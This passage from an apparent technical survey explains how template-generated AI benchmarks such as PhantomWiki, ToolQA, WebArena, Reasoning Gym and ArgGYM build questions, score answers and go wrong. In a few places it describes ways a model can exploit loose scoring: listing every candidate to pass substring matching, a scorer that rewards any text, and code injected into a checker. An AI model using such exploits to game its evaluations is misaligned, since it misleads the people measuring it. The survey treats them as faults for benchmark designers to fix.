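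A third setup gave the model only the four articles that most resembled the question, and scores ranged from 5 to 21%. This method can't follow a chain of relationships from one article to the next. For "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?", it can find David's article, but the friend's article is unlikely to be among the four because the question doesn't include the friend's name.

The prompt also affected scores. In the 50-person worlds, GPT-4o's score fell from 50.7% to 27.2% when the prompt had no worked examples and asked only for the answer. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which reasons at length before answering even when not asked to, lost only ten percentage points.

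Scores varied little between the three worlds, with standard errors of at most about three points. (To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4o on only one world in most setups.) But all the worlds shared the same 50 templates, so the standard errors don't measure how much scores would change with other kinds of questions. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

Generating the worlds took little compute. On eight processor cores, with questions of depth 10, a world of 1,000 people took about 3 seconds and one of 100,000 took less than six minutes. A world of a million took 3.9 hours, including 3.5 hours to generate the questions.

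### Does a new world prevent contamination?

It's easy to keep a particular world out of the training data. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, so there are 2^1225 possible friendship networks, or about 10^369, before counting families, jobs and hobbies. The main risk is that someone trains on the test world. The generator is public, and the script that comes with *PhantomWiki* uses seed 1, so anyone can recreate the worlds it generates. A private seed would prevent this. PARAMETR-Bench, covered later, includes tests for leaked seeds.

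Invented worlds also remove the advantage a model gets from recalling facts about real things. *SynthWorlds* (2025) has two matching sets of articles and questions, one about real things and the other with invented names in their place. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.6% on the real version and 15.6% on the invented one, even though it could search the articles in both. Recalled facts probably account for most of that eight-point gap.

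But the grammar and sentence templates stay the same in every world, so a model can be trained on them. Gong and colleagues describe their benchmark as resistant to contamination but leave testing that claim to future work. Two later studies by members of the same group partly test it, although their purpose was to train models.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 10,000 questions from 31 PhantomWiki worlds, using F1 as the reward. They tested the models on three new worlds that shared no facts with the training worlds. Scores rose at every level of difficulty, including on questions longer than any in the training set. Some of the improvement was general, since scores also rose for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on five sets of questions about the real world, by 56 to 131% of their starting values.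 Gains were less consistent for models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

*PhantomEnvironments* trained models to search for answers in a single world of 1,000 people, with about 55,000 questions. The models did as well in a new world of the same size as in the old one, at every level of difficulty. A common check for contamination compares scores on old and new instances. It would have detected none here, even though the models had practiced extensively on the same kinds of questions.

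Training can also raise a model's benchmark score without a matching improvement elsewhere. Kabra, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate worked solutions from GSM-∞, a generator of arithmetic word problems. Its accuracy on new problems from the generator rose from 14% to 77%, while its F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, fell from 59% to 58%. HotpotQA doesn't test arithmetic, so the model may still have improved at other word problems. But when they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, on the same data, both scores rose, to 85% on GSM-∞ and 67% on HotpotQA.

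If a model's training data are unknown, a high PhantomWiki score could therefore reflect either general skill or practice on the question forms. Testing the model on a world generated from a new seed can't distinguish the two. Questions with a different structure, like those in CLOSURE, would be more informative.

### Adding facts and questions

A new attribute, such as a home town, should be easy to add. The designer would need a list of towns, a way to assign them, a sentence template for the articles and a Prolog fact for each person. The grammar could then use the attribute in questions of any length. A new rule linking people with the same job could define a relation such as *colleague*. Events would be harder to add, because facts could change over time and the rules and questions would have to handle dates. Gong and colleagues suggest events as a future extension.

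Each new kind of question needs a grammar rule and a matching query fragment. For the search study, Kabra and colleagues added comparisons, such as whether the friend of Alice's parent is older than Bob's sister, and questions with up to three extra conditions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading". They could keep the same articles, but they had to extend the generator's code, its grammar and its queries. They also rebalanced the questions so that no level of difficulty dominated.

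The extra conditions unexpectedly taught models to paste the whole question into the search tool instead of breaking it into steps, because a rare hobby or a date of birth can identify an article by itself. The models did the same with real-world questions, and answered them correctly less often than models trained on plain chains. For example, when asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", one model searched for the full question, then tried five near-copies of it and gave the wrong song. A model trained on plain chains first looked up the performer, Julian Lennon, and then found "Hey Jude".

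Both training studies left out the "how many" questions. Kabra, Yin and colleagues did so to exclude counting as a separate skill, and the search study found these questions too easy to exploit, perhaps because small numbers are easy to guess. The reference answers to these questions can also be surprising. In one worked example, the question is how many uncles the friend of Stacia Toombs has. Toombs has five friends. Four have no uncles and the fifth has one, and the expected answer is "0,1".

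The search study also found a bias in the original generator. It filled each template's chain from one end to the other, so people on the edges of the network of relationships, such as those with few friends, were the answer too often. The replacement picks a random position in the chain, puts a person there and works outward in both directions.

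## ToolQA and WebArena: questions about existing data

PhantomWiki has a complete record of its world because its generator creates every fact. Real data, such as flight records and shop databases, have gaps, ties and people who share a name. Two benchmarks from 2023 fill their templates from such data. *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to compute the answers to 1,430 questions from 117 templates. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 812 tasks from 241 templates and worked out each answer or check by hand. The models tested in both papers are long obsolete, but in October 2026 researchers were still running WebArena's tasks and finding faults in its scoring.

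### Sampling a flight

ToolQA tests whether a language model can find answers with tools such as a database filter, a calculator and a Python interpreter. Its data include about four million flights, daily coffee prices, Yelp businesses, Airbnb listings and a network of research papers. Zhuang and colleagues gave ChatGPT some of the data, asked it to propose template questions, and kept those that a model could answer from the data but not from memory.

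One template is "Did the flight from {Origin} to {Dest} on {Date} get canceled or diverted?" The generator samples values from the flight table, for example LAX (Los Angeles), MDW (Chicago Midway) and 9 January 2022. A short program then finds the answer:

```
load the flight table
keep rows with Origin = LAX, Dest = MDW, Date = 2022-01-09
read the Cancelled and Diverted columns
```

ToolQA defines a function for each operation, such as loading or filtering data, and combines the functions into one chain per template. The same chain computes the answer to every question generated from that template.

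If a generator drew the two airports and the date separately from the dataset, most combinations would match no flight. Taking all three from one randomly chosen row guarantees at least one match, but a route with ten flights a day then comes up ten times as often as one with a single daily flight. To sample routes evenly, a designer can draw the route first and then a date with a flight on that route.

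Filling in a question from one row also doesn't guarantee that only that row matches it. If an airline flies from Los Angeles to Midway three times in a day and cancels one of the flights, "yes" and "no" are both defensible answers to whether its flight was cancelled. Most of ToolQA's simpler flight templates avoid this by including the airline and flight number.

### Four answers to one question

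Answering ToolQA's harder questions requires combining data from many rows. One template is "What percentage of the flights from {ORIGIN} were delayed on {FLIGHTDATE}?" Suppose an airport had five departing flights scheduled on the chosen date (the figures are invented).

| Flight | Minutes late leaving |
|---|---|
| A | −4 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 6 |
| D | 22 |
| E | no value (canceled) |

Two of the five flights left late, which is 40%, or 50% if the canceled flight is excluded. US airline statistics usually count a flight as delayed only if it is at least 15 minutes late, which would make the answer 20%, or 25% without the canceled flight. ToolQA's flight table has separate columns for the exact delay and for delays of 15 minutes or more, so a model could reasonably use either. It could also use arrival times, since flight D may have made up time in the air.

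The program has to use one of these answers as the reference. ToolQA then puts the response and the reference answer into a uniform format and requires an exact match, so a model that used another sensible definition fails. The designer can fix this by asking what share of all scheduled flights, including canceled ones, left at least 15 minutes late, for which the answer is 20%.

Exact matching can also mark a response as wrong when it agrees with the reference. An example question in ToolQA's prompt asks how many extra minutes a flight from Atlanta to Orlando took. The plane left 7 minutes early and arrived 17 minutes early, so the expected answer is −10. The reply "it was 10 minutes shorter than scheduled" would be right but would not match.

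Ties are likely in questions such as "Which {CATEGORY} business has the highest star rating in {CITY}, {STATE}?" Yelp rounds the ratings in its data to the nearest half star, so a large city will usually have several restaurants with five stars. If the program sorts the businesses and takes the first, its choice among the tied ones is arbitrary. Another template produces questions about when to schedule a meeting with someone between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. These have many right answers on most days, so they need a checker that accepts any free time.

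A question that identifies a record by name is ambiguous when several records share that name. The Yelp template "What state is {NAME} located in?" has no single answer for a chain with restaurants in several states. Most of the other Yelp templates add a postal code, and most of the simple Airbnb ones add the listing's ID number. The templates about researchers use only names. In one example from ToolQA's prompt, the question is how many collaborators Chao Zhang has in the paper network, and the answer is six. One of ToolQA's authors is also called Chao Zhang, but none of his four coauthors on that paper is among the six, so the example is probably about a different Chao Zhang.

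Zhuang and colleagues did not estimate how often such problems affected their reference answers. They read through the errors of an agent based on GPT-3.5 and described seven types, including wrong inputs to a tool and searches of the wrong dataset. All seven are failures of the agent or its tools, not faulty questions or reference answers. That agent had the best score on the hard questions, 8.2%, and the best score on the easy ones was 43.1%. With scores that low, even a substantial share of bad reference answers would have been hard to notice.

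ChatGPT without tools scored 5.6% on the easy questions and 2.0% on the hard ones, which suggests that few answers could be recalled or guessed. It did better on the easy Yelp questions (15%), some of which need only a yes or no. Its best result was 26%, on 100 math problems from GSM8K, which were not generated from templates. The researchers had chosen problems that ChatGPT got wrong on an earlier attempt. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a question is beyond a model, in this benchmark or any other that selects questions this way.

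### Answers written by hand

WebArena consists of working copies of websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and a map. They contain data from real sites, including about 90,000 products and 127,000 forum posts. An agent clicks and types in a browser, already logged in as a user with a history of orders or posts.

Zhou and colleagues wrote templates such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" and chose the parameters themselves, producing an average of just over three tasks per template. No program computes the answer from the parameters. For example, the stored answer to "Find the customer name and email with phone number 8015551212" is Sean Miller, sean@gmail.com, and someone would have to look up the answer for any other phone number.

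Two people answered each information question, and a third decided when they disagreed. For tasks that change a website, three of the researchers wrote programs to check the result. For example, if the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program finds the latest post, confirms that it is in the "nyc" section and looks for the words "a car in NYC".

A person who looks up each answer can notice that two customers share a phone number and choose a different one. People are less reliable at counting. Another task is to find the customer who has canceled the most orders, and someone reading the order history could easily miss a cancellation or a tie. That mistake would affect only one task, whereas a mistake in one of ToolQA's programs affects about 12 questions on average.

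Hand-picked parameters can also make tasks from the same template very different in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" requires the agent to copy one code project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, requires it to find and copy several.

### Exact, substring and fuzzy matching

WebArena compares written answers with the reference in three ways. Exact matching requires the same text. Substring matching requires the reference to appear in the response. In fuzzy matching, an LLM judge (GPT-4 in the original version) decides whether the two mean the same thing. For the question about canceled orders, the reference answer is "Samantha Jones". The table applies the first two rules to invented responses.

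| Response | Exact | Substring | Actually correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha Jones | pass | pass | yes |
| It was Samantha Jones. | fail | pass | yes |
| Jones, Samantha | fail | fail | yes |
| Samantha Jones or Jane Smith | fail | pass | no |

Exact matching suits answers with one standard form, and it works better if the prompt specifies that form. Substring matching allows extra words, but an agent can pass by listing every candidate. Short reference answers are especially risky, since a simple search for "21" also matches "121".

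Fuzzy matching handles differences in wording. Zhou and colleagues used it for 82 tasks, 49 of which had a date or a length of time as the answer. They tested the judge on 1,800 generated comparisons of dates and durations, such as "Nov 3, 2022" with "2022/11/03", and it made no mistakes. They also checked 40 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 39, but with so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 87%. The judge compares the response only with the stored answer, so if that answer is wrong, even an accurate judge will reject correct responses.

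### Auditing WebArena

The best agent in 2023 completed 14.4% of WebArena's tasks. Computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of 170 tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the task, answering only part of it or leaving it unfinished. As agents approached the students' level, faults in the tasks mattered more.

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20% of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors, citing three earlier sources. In one task, the agent must buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The expected response is that this can't be done, because the shop can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and failed the task. Its purchase seems to fit a reasonable reading of the request, even if other products had the same rating.

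The company H reviewed the whole dataset before testing its own agent. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) reports corrections to 71 of the 812 tasks, or about 9%. Some corrections fixed wrong stored answers, such as a task that expected 24 orders when the correct count was 21. Others changed web addresses, loosened checks or fixed typos such as "canlled".

Andreux and colleagues also replaced exact and substring matching with a majority vote of five LLM judges. By their count, 176 tasks had used substring matching and only 45 exact matching, so the change could lower scores as well as raise them. Their agent scored 67.4% with the judges alone and 69.6% with both the judges and the corrected tasks. The difference is about 18 tasks, far fewer than the 71 corrected tasks, presumably because many corrections were minor and the agent still failed some of those tasks. Neither score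 is strictly comparable with earlier results, because the team had changed the scoring rules for a test of its own agent.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues examined agents' runs instead of the task definitions. They used a subset of 165 tasks that its makers had already filtered and cleaned, and ran GPT-5.5 on all of them in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. Whenever WebArena's checks failed a run, human reviewers compared the agent's answer, the screenshots and the state of the website with the instructions.

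| Setting | Passed by WebArena | Successful after review | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 actions, guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 actions, guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 |

In total, WebArena had wrongly failed 47 of the 468 runs it failed, or about a tenth. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format and changes to a website that the check missed. In other cases, the agent finished the task but ended the run in a way that the checker didn't accept. Most of these errors came from over-strict checking, unlike the corrected order count in Surfer 2's review.

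An over-strict check can only lower a score, while a wrong reference answer can also raise it by rewarding an agent that makes the same mistake as the annotator. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so their corrections could only raise the scores. They would have missed any runs that passed undeservedly because of a wrong reference answer or a loose substring match.

The errors also distorted comparisons between settings. When the limit was raised from 15 to 25 actions, the agent without guidance appeared to complete six fewer tasks. After the review, the difference was only one task. The original scores might have led a developer to conclude that extra actions were harmful.

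### Filtering records before filling the template

Many of these problems are avoidable if the generator checks the data before asking a question. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EMemBench*, use this approach to test agents' memory. An agent plays a text adventure or a simple survival game, and a program records every step. The generator turns the record into about 80 questions, which the same agent then answers. Its procedure, slightly simplified, is:

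```
for each template:
    list the candidate values in the record
    remove candidates that fail the template's preconditions
    choose up to two at random, using the seed
    fill the blanks and compute the answer
    keep the question if it passes a final validation
```

One template is "After first obtaining '{item}', how many steps later is '{item}' obtained again?" Suppose a player picks up a lamp at step 12, a coin at step 20 and another coin at step 31. The question makes sense only for an item that the player picked up at least twice, so the item must be the coin, and the answer is 31 − 20 = 11.

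EMemBench's generator also deliberately produces questions with false premises. One might be when the player first found a sword, in a game where swords exist but this player never found one. The correct response is "not answerable". WebArena has impossible tasks too, but its designers had to judge that each one was impossible, while EMemBench's program can establish from the game record that the event never happened.

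Li and colleagues handle ties in two ways. For questions about when the player was closest to a lake, they include an instruction to give the first such step if there is a tie. For questions about the way to the nearest tree, the program stores one route to each of the equally near trees and accepts any of those routes, but it doesn't store other, equally short routes to the same tree. Both methods are usually better than discarding ties, which in the Yelp example would remove most large cities and leave mainly places with few businesses. The conditions in GSM-Symbolic changed the mix of numbers in a similar way.

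This design still depends on the program being right. In the published pseudocode for finding routes, the program searches the map from the end of the game, even when the question is about an earlier step. If a player digs through a rock at step 150, the "shortest route" computed for step 100 could pass through that rock while it was still there. Replaying the route in the game would detect this error, but checking for missing values or ties would not.

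EMemBench's matching rules depend on the type of answer. Whole numbers must be equal, though "1.0" counts as 1, and decimals can differ by up to 1%. Dates, email addresses and similar strings must match exactly. Other text gets partial credit for similar spelling:

```
similarity = 1 − (edits needed / length of the longer text)
score      = similarity if it is above 0.5, otherwise 0
```

An edit adds, removes or replaces one character. The rule deducts little for small spelling mistakes, but it works poorly for directions. Changing "south" to "north" takes two edits in five letters, so a player who went north but answers "south" scores 0.6. Answering "move_left" instead of "move_right" also scores 0.6. Exact matching would be better for answers from a short, fixed list, such as the moves in a game.

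Li and colleagues also had people play the text games and answer the questions with the record in front of them. The participants scored 65.6%, above the best AI agent's 51.9%. Many of their mistakes were real errors, such as miscounting or looking at the wrong step, and a 60-second limit also lowered their scores. But some found the right passage and lost credit for paraphrasing it. Testing people with full access to the data can reveal generated questions that are unclear or scored too strictly.

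### What a new dataset requires

Adding rows to an existing ToolQA table requires no new work on the templates or programs. Adding a table requires new templates, people to filter them and a program for each one. The network of academic papers also needed four tools of its own, because its records form a graph. Prose is harder to add, since a program can't reliably extract facts from it. For a set of diary entries, Zhuang and colleagues started with 9,494 structured records of who did what and when, and had ChatGPT describe each one in a sentence or more. A program can then compute answers from the records, but those answers are only correct for the diary entries if ChatGPT's descriptions are accurate. The articles a language model wrote for PhantomWiki were not accurate.

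ToolQA used recent flights and prices so that they would not be in models' training data, but that protection has weakened as newer models train on later data. A model is still unlikely to have memorized the delay of one flight among four million, but it might well be able to give a coffee price or a business's location without looking it up.

A new WebArena site requires much more: a working copy of the website, realistic data, a user account with a history and a way to restore the initial state after each run. The copy has to stay frozen because new orders or posts could make the stored answers wrong. Of the benchmarks covered later, MCP-Universe handles changing data by fetching the correct answers at scoring time, while AndroidWorld and AppWorld use programs to check the data inside apps.

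Writing good tasks is slow even when the websites already exist. Miyai and colleagues spent more than 300 hours making 532 new tasks from 117 templates on WebArena's sites, or at least 34 minutes per task. They told agents exactly how to format their answers and had three people check the tasks for each site. They still found many ambiguities only when agents attempted the tasks, so they went through several rounds of testing and revision.

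EMemBench can make questions about any new playthrough of a supported game without human help. But supporting a new game first requires a program that records its state and events. Templates that ask what happened at a given step transfer fairly easily, but questions about routes or the order of events need rules specific to the game and careful validation. Li and colleagues give this work as the main reason they cover so few kinds of game.

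## Reasoning Gym: puzzles with many valid answers

A scrambled Rubik's Cube has countless correct solutions, so a benchmark can't store them all. Reasoning Gym, an open-source Python library from 2025, instead gives every puzzle generator its own scoring function. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) describes "over 100" generators for puzzles in algebra, logic, mazes, Sudoku and other areas, and the categories in its overview add up to 102. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer et al., 2026) starts from 104 generators in its translation of the library, and *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) reports 105 in its audit. The library is mainly meant for training models, which complicates its use as a test.

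### One contract for every generator

All the generators follow the same contract. Each one takes a configuration and a seed, produces items in a standard format, and scores responses to those items. In slightly simplified Python:

```
data = create_dataset("countdown", size=10, seed=42, max_numbers=5)
item = data[0]                      →  question, answer, metadata
data.score_answer(response, item)   →  a score from 0 to 1
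```

The configuration here limits each puzzle to five numbers. Each item contains a question, one stored answer and metadata, such as the grid of a maze. The scoring function receives the whole item, so it can compare the response with the stored answer when only that answer is correct, or use the metadata to check the response when many answers are correct.

Datasets generated from nearby seeds can contain the same puzzles. Each item's seed is the dataset's seed plus the item's position, according to the documentation of Verifiers' *ReasoningGymEnv*, a wrapper that connects Reasoning Gym to training software. Item 1 from seed 42 is therefore the same puzzle as item 0 from seed 43. If a developer trained a model on 20,000 items from seed 42 and tested it on 500 items from seed 43, with the same configuration, the model would already have seen all 500 test items.

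Seeds that are far apart avoid this overlap, but only if the generator has enough instances. With its default settings, the prime factorization generator picks a number from 2 to 1,000, so it has only 999 possible questions. 20,000 draws would almost certainly include every one. Stojanovski and colleagues write that no two generated instances are identical, which can't be true of this generator.

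### Checking a Countdown answer

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 10 and 25, the target is 120, and the player must use each number exactly once. The stored answer is 25×4 + 10×2.

| Response | Same as the stored answer? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 25×4 + 10×2 | yes | yes |
| 10×2 + 4×25 | no | yes |
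| 4×(25 + 10/2) | no | yes |
| 60 + 60 | no | no, these numbers weren't given |
| 25×4 + 10 + 10 | no | no, it uses 10 twice and omits 2 |
| (25 + 4)×10/2 | no | no, it equals 145 |

Exact matching would reject two of the three correct responses. Swapping the order of the terms gives eight ways to write the stored solution alone. Comparing values doesn't work either, because "60 + 60" also equals 120. A checker can ignore the stored answer and test the rules of the puzzle:

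```
format      find the final answer; allow only numbers, + − × / and brackets
numbers     list the numbers used; they must be 2, 4, 10 and 25, once each
arithmetic  evaluate the expression with exact fractions
result      pass if the value equals 120
```

The format test also protects the computer that runs the checker. If the checker ran the response as Python code without this test, a model could include other commands in its response, and the computer would run them too.

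Exact fractions matter because a checker that rounds to whole numbers would accept an expression worth 120.4 when the target is 120. A checker that allows a small percentage error can accept wrong answers when the numbers are large. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested several checkers for mathematical answers with deliberately wrong responses. One of them, sympy-cascade, rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more. Countdown's targets stop at 1,000, but Reasoning Gym's hard multiplication problems have factors of up to eight digits.

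As with Sudoku, checking a Countdown answer takes much less work than finding one. If every number must be used once, the number of possible expressions is:

```
orders × ways to place brackets × choices of operation

4 numbers:   4! × 5 × 4³      =  7,680
9 numbers:   9! × 1,430 × 4⁸  ≈  34 trillion
```

Many of these expressions are equivalent, but the number of different ones still grows very quickly. Checking an expression with nine numbers takes only eight operations. The generator can create a random expression first and use its value as the target. Charkhabi and a coauthor note in a Stanford student project that computers can also solve Countdown by trying every combination, and that programs that do so are readily available.

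Puzzles that ask for the best answer are harder to check. A program can follow a proposed route through a maze to confirm that it reaches the exit, but it also needs to know the length of the shortest route. The stored answer is still useful here, because the checker can accept any valid route of the same length.

### Faulty scorers

A checker can apply a puzzle's rules correctly and still misgrade a response if it reads the wrong part. The Countdown checker in Oumi, a toolkit for training models, reads only the last line and takes the last answer marked there, so a correct solution fails if the model adds a remark on the next line. A parser that accepted a correct expression anywhere in the response would reward lists of guesses, as WebArena's substring matching does.

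Sileo and colleagues found serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 generators. In six others, the scorer compared responses with a single stored answer even though other answers could be valid. Some examples:

| Puzzle | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Game of Life pattern stops changing | The scorer treats any text as "true" | Every nonempty response gets full marks |
| Robot arms moving boxes | The scorer skips invalid moves and counts the boxes delivered | A plan that breaks the rules can earn credit |
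| Capturing stones in Go | The generator adds a random stone after choosing the best move | The stored move may capture nothing |
| Filling a grid to match given totals | The scorer compares every cell with one stored grid | Other valid grids fail |
| Finding an input that gives a certain output | The scorer never runs the program on the proposed input | Other valid inputs fail |

The last two faults are surprising because the library's interface is designed for puzzles with many solutions. The interface allows a generator's designer to write a proper test of answers, but it can't ensure that they do.

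For the audit, Sileo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 review the code, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered sample puzzles at the easiest settings. People then confirmed the suspected faults. The sampling flagged only responses that lost marks, so it could not have caught the fault in the Game of Life scorer, which gives every answer full marks. Finding such a fault requires reading the code or deliberately submitting wrong answers. Sileo and colleagues also maintain a rival collection of 50 generators, which they had corrected repeatedly, so they don't treat the number of faults as a fair comparison of quality. Their generators come with an automatic test that submits the stored answer, answers to unrelated puzzles, and empty or malformed responses.

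If the puzzles count equally, one scorer that accepts every answer can raise a model's average by at most about one point. It does more harm in training, where it rewards the model for writing anything.

Partial credit can also mislead, as with PhantomWiki's F1 scores. If a Countdown checker gave 0.1 for a readable expression with the wrong value, a model that never reached the target could still average 10%. In their training experiments, Stojanovski and colleagues gave up to 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for proper formatting. Rewards rose sharply at the start, partly because the models learned the format. The researchers left the formatting points out of their test scores.

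### Registering a new generator

Reasoning Gym has a registry that links each generator's name to its code. To add a puzzle, a programmer writes the configuration, the generator and the scoring function, then registers them under a new name. Each item's metadata includes that name, so a training program can look up the right scorer without any code specific to the puzzle. The program can also mix puzzles by name, for example using twice as many puzzles about counting animals' legs as puzzles about reading decorative lettering.

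Other people can therefore extend the collection without changing the software that uses it. Reasoning Core, the collection by Sileo and colleagues, can register its own puzzles in Reasoning Gym. *TRON* (2026) applies the same pattern of generators and checkers to 520 environments with pictures, in a separate system.

Dobler and colleagues moved the English text of the puzzles into separate template files, so that adding a language to a puzzle requires only one new file. They translated 94 of the 104 puzzles into 13 languages, and native speakers checked the translations in ten of those languages. To avoid problems with plurals, they changed phrases like "3 tigers" to "tiger: 3". They left out puzzles that depended too heavily on English, such as changing HAND into GLEE one letter at a time. They also left out some date questions. One asked how long a database query took if it started on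 05/12/2013 and ended on 06/12/2013. The stored answer was 31 days, but a European reader would read the day before the month and answer one day.

The registry ensures that a program can find a scorer, but it doesn't guarantee that the scorer is correct. Correcting a scorer changes the results, so anyone comparing scores should record the library version as well as the seed and configuration.

### Scores at different difficulty settings

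Stojanovski and colleagues defined an easy and a hard configuration for each puzzle and tested models from 2024 and 2025. On the hard configurations, o3-mini scored 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and Grok 3 Mini 55.1%. Models without special training in reasoning scored lower, with Llama 4 Maverick at 41.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40.3%.

Reasoning Gym describes a "difficulty cliff" between the two settings. o3-mini's score dropped by 71.9 percentage points on code puzzles, 33.8 on graph puzzles and 25.6 on algorithms. But the code category has only two generators, and the scorer for one of them, the puzzle about finding an input, rejects valid alternative answers. The largest drop is therefore weak evidence about programming in general.

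The "hard" label is also unreliable for some puzzles. Hard Countdown uses three to nine numbers and easy Countdown uses four to six, so some hard puzzles have fewer numbers than any easy one. The hard 4×4 Sudokus are probably easier than the easy ones, because they have six to ten blanks rather than eight to twelve. Full-sized Sudoku has the same settings at both levels. Designers can avoid such mistakes by measuring difficulty on real models, and PARAMETR-Bench, covered later, adjusts difficulty automatically.

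In March 2026, Dobler and colleagues published scores for a newer group of small open models at three difficulty settings. They used 50 instances of each puzzle and gave each model eight attempts at each instance. The table shows average percentage accuracy in English. The lower and higher settings are a quarter and three quarters of the way up each puzzle's difficulty scale.

| Model | Default | Lower setting | Higher setting |
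|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1 | 23.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 | 44.8 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.1 | 54.2 | 36.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.2 | 49.2 | 35.5 |

The default settings were the easiest, because they include some trivial puzzles. Qwen3-14B's score nearly halves between the first column and the last, so a Reasoning Gym score is hard to interpret without its configuration. The models' ranking also depends on how attempts are counted. At the default settings, gpt-oss-20b solved 84.0% of the puzzles at least once in eight attempts and Qwen3-14B solved 80.1%, which reverses their order in the table.

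The language of the puzzle also affected scores. Qwen3-14B scored 55.4% in Swahili at the default settings, almost 13 points below its English score. Part of that gap may come from the translations, since native speakers didn't check the Swahili. The Qwen models also sometimes gave the right answer in English, such as "green" when a German puzzle required "grün", and the scorer marked it wrong.

### Training and testing on the same generators

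The PhantomWiki studies showed that training on a generator also helps with new instances. Such training is common. The list of projects that use Reasoning Gym includes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026. Scores on new instances are hard to compare between models that have trained on these generators and models that haven't.

Testing a model on generators it didn't train on shows how much of the skill carries over. Stojanovski and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on several puzzles from one category, then tested it on another puzzle from that category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, to 16.7%, but by only 2.0 points in pattern recognition. In games, it rose from zero to 3.3%. Each test used only 50 problems, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

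Training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics puzzles raised the same model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. Another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained only 1.1 points. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, less than the margin of error.

### ArgGYM's separate test sets

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026) keeps its test instances strictly apart from the training data. It has twelve tasks about conclusions that new information can overturn. For example, a shop is probably open because it is Monday, unless that Monday is a public holiday. The tasks express such facts, rules and exceptions mostly in symbols, and a program called an argumentation engine works out which claims stand.

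In six of the tasks, the model must change the rules or facts to produce a certain result, such as making an accepted claim fail. Many changes can work, so the checker applies the model's changes, runs the engine again and inspects the outcome. AndroidWorld and AppWorld, covered in the next section, similarly check the data an agent leaves in apps.

The checker also rejects answers more than twice as long as the shortest solution the generator found. This limit prevents a model from adding rules indiscriminately, but it can also reject a solution that works. Deveci and colleagues checked the engine against an independently written one on 11,400 sets of rules and facts, and the two engines' results matched on the status of every claim.

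ArgGYM's generator takes a task, a level from 1 to 15, two settings for how to weigh conflicting arguments, and a seed. The frozen test set has two instances for every combination:

```
12 tasks × 15 levels × 2 × 2 settings × 2 instances = 1,440
```

Training uses new instances with different seeds. The researchers had used a model's scores on the frozen set to help choose the training tasks and levels, so they made a second set of 1,440 instances for the main test. They trained Qwen3.5-4B only on selected combinations of task and level, none above level 12. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

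| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Second test set, all instances | 20.4 | 53.3 |
| Untrained combinations, levels 1–12 | 15.5 | 45.2 |
| Levels 13–15 | 6.2 | 38.4 |
| BoardgameQA (conflicting information) | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| LogicBench (logical reasoning) | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 74.4 | 79.8 |

The model also improved at difficulty levels above those in its training, so it hadn't just memorized instances. But its scores on most outside tests barely changed. Much of the gain on GPQA Diamond came from finishing more answers within the length limit. On questions the model finished both before and after training, the gain was only 1.9 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

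Training had a large effect on the model's ranking. The trained model scored 52.7% on the frozen set, above the much larger Qwen3.5-27B (39.3%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (45.0%), neither of which the researchers had trained on ArgGYM. Both test sets come from the same twelve generators as the training data, so a leaderboard would need to show which models had trained on data from those generators. Otherwise, readers might conclude that the smallest model was the best at this kind of reasoning.

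The gains were also uneven across tasks. Accuracy on the six tasks that require changing the rules or facts rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, while accuracy on the six analysis tasks rose from 16.4% to 26.6%. Deveci and colleagues report partial credit separately, which matters most in the analysis tasks. When Qwen3.5-27B had to give the status of several claims, it averaged 88.7% with partial credit but got every claim right in only 35.8% of instances.

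The frozen set is public, so developers may train future models on it, deliberately or not. If that happens, the generators can produce a replacement, but developers would have to rerun the older models to compare them fairly with new ones.

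## AndroidWorld and AppWorld: tasks checked by inspecting the app's data

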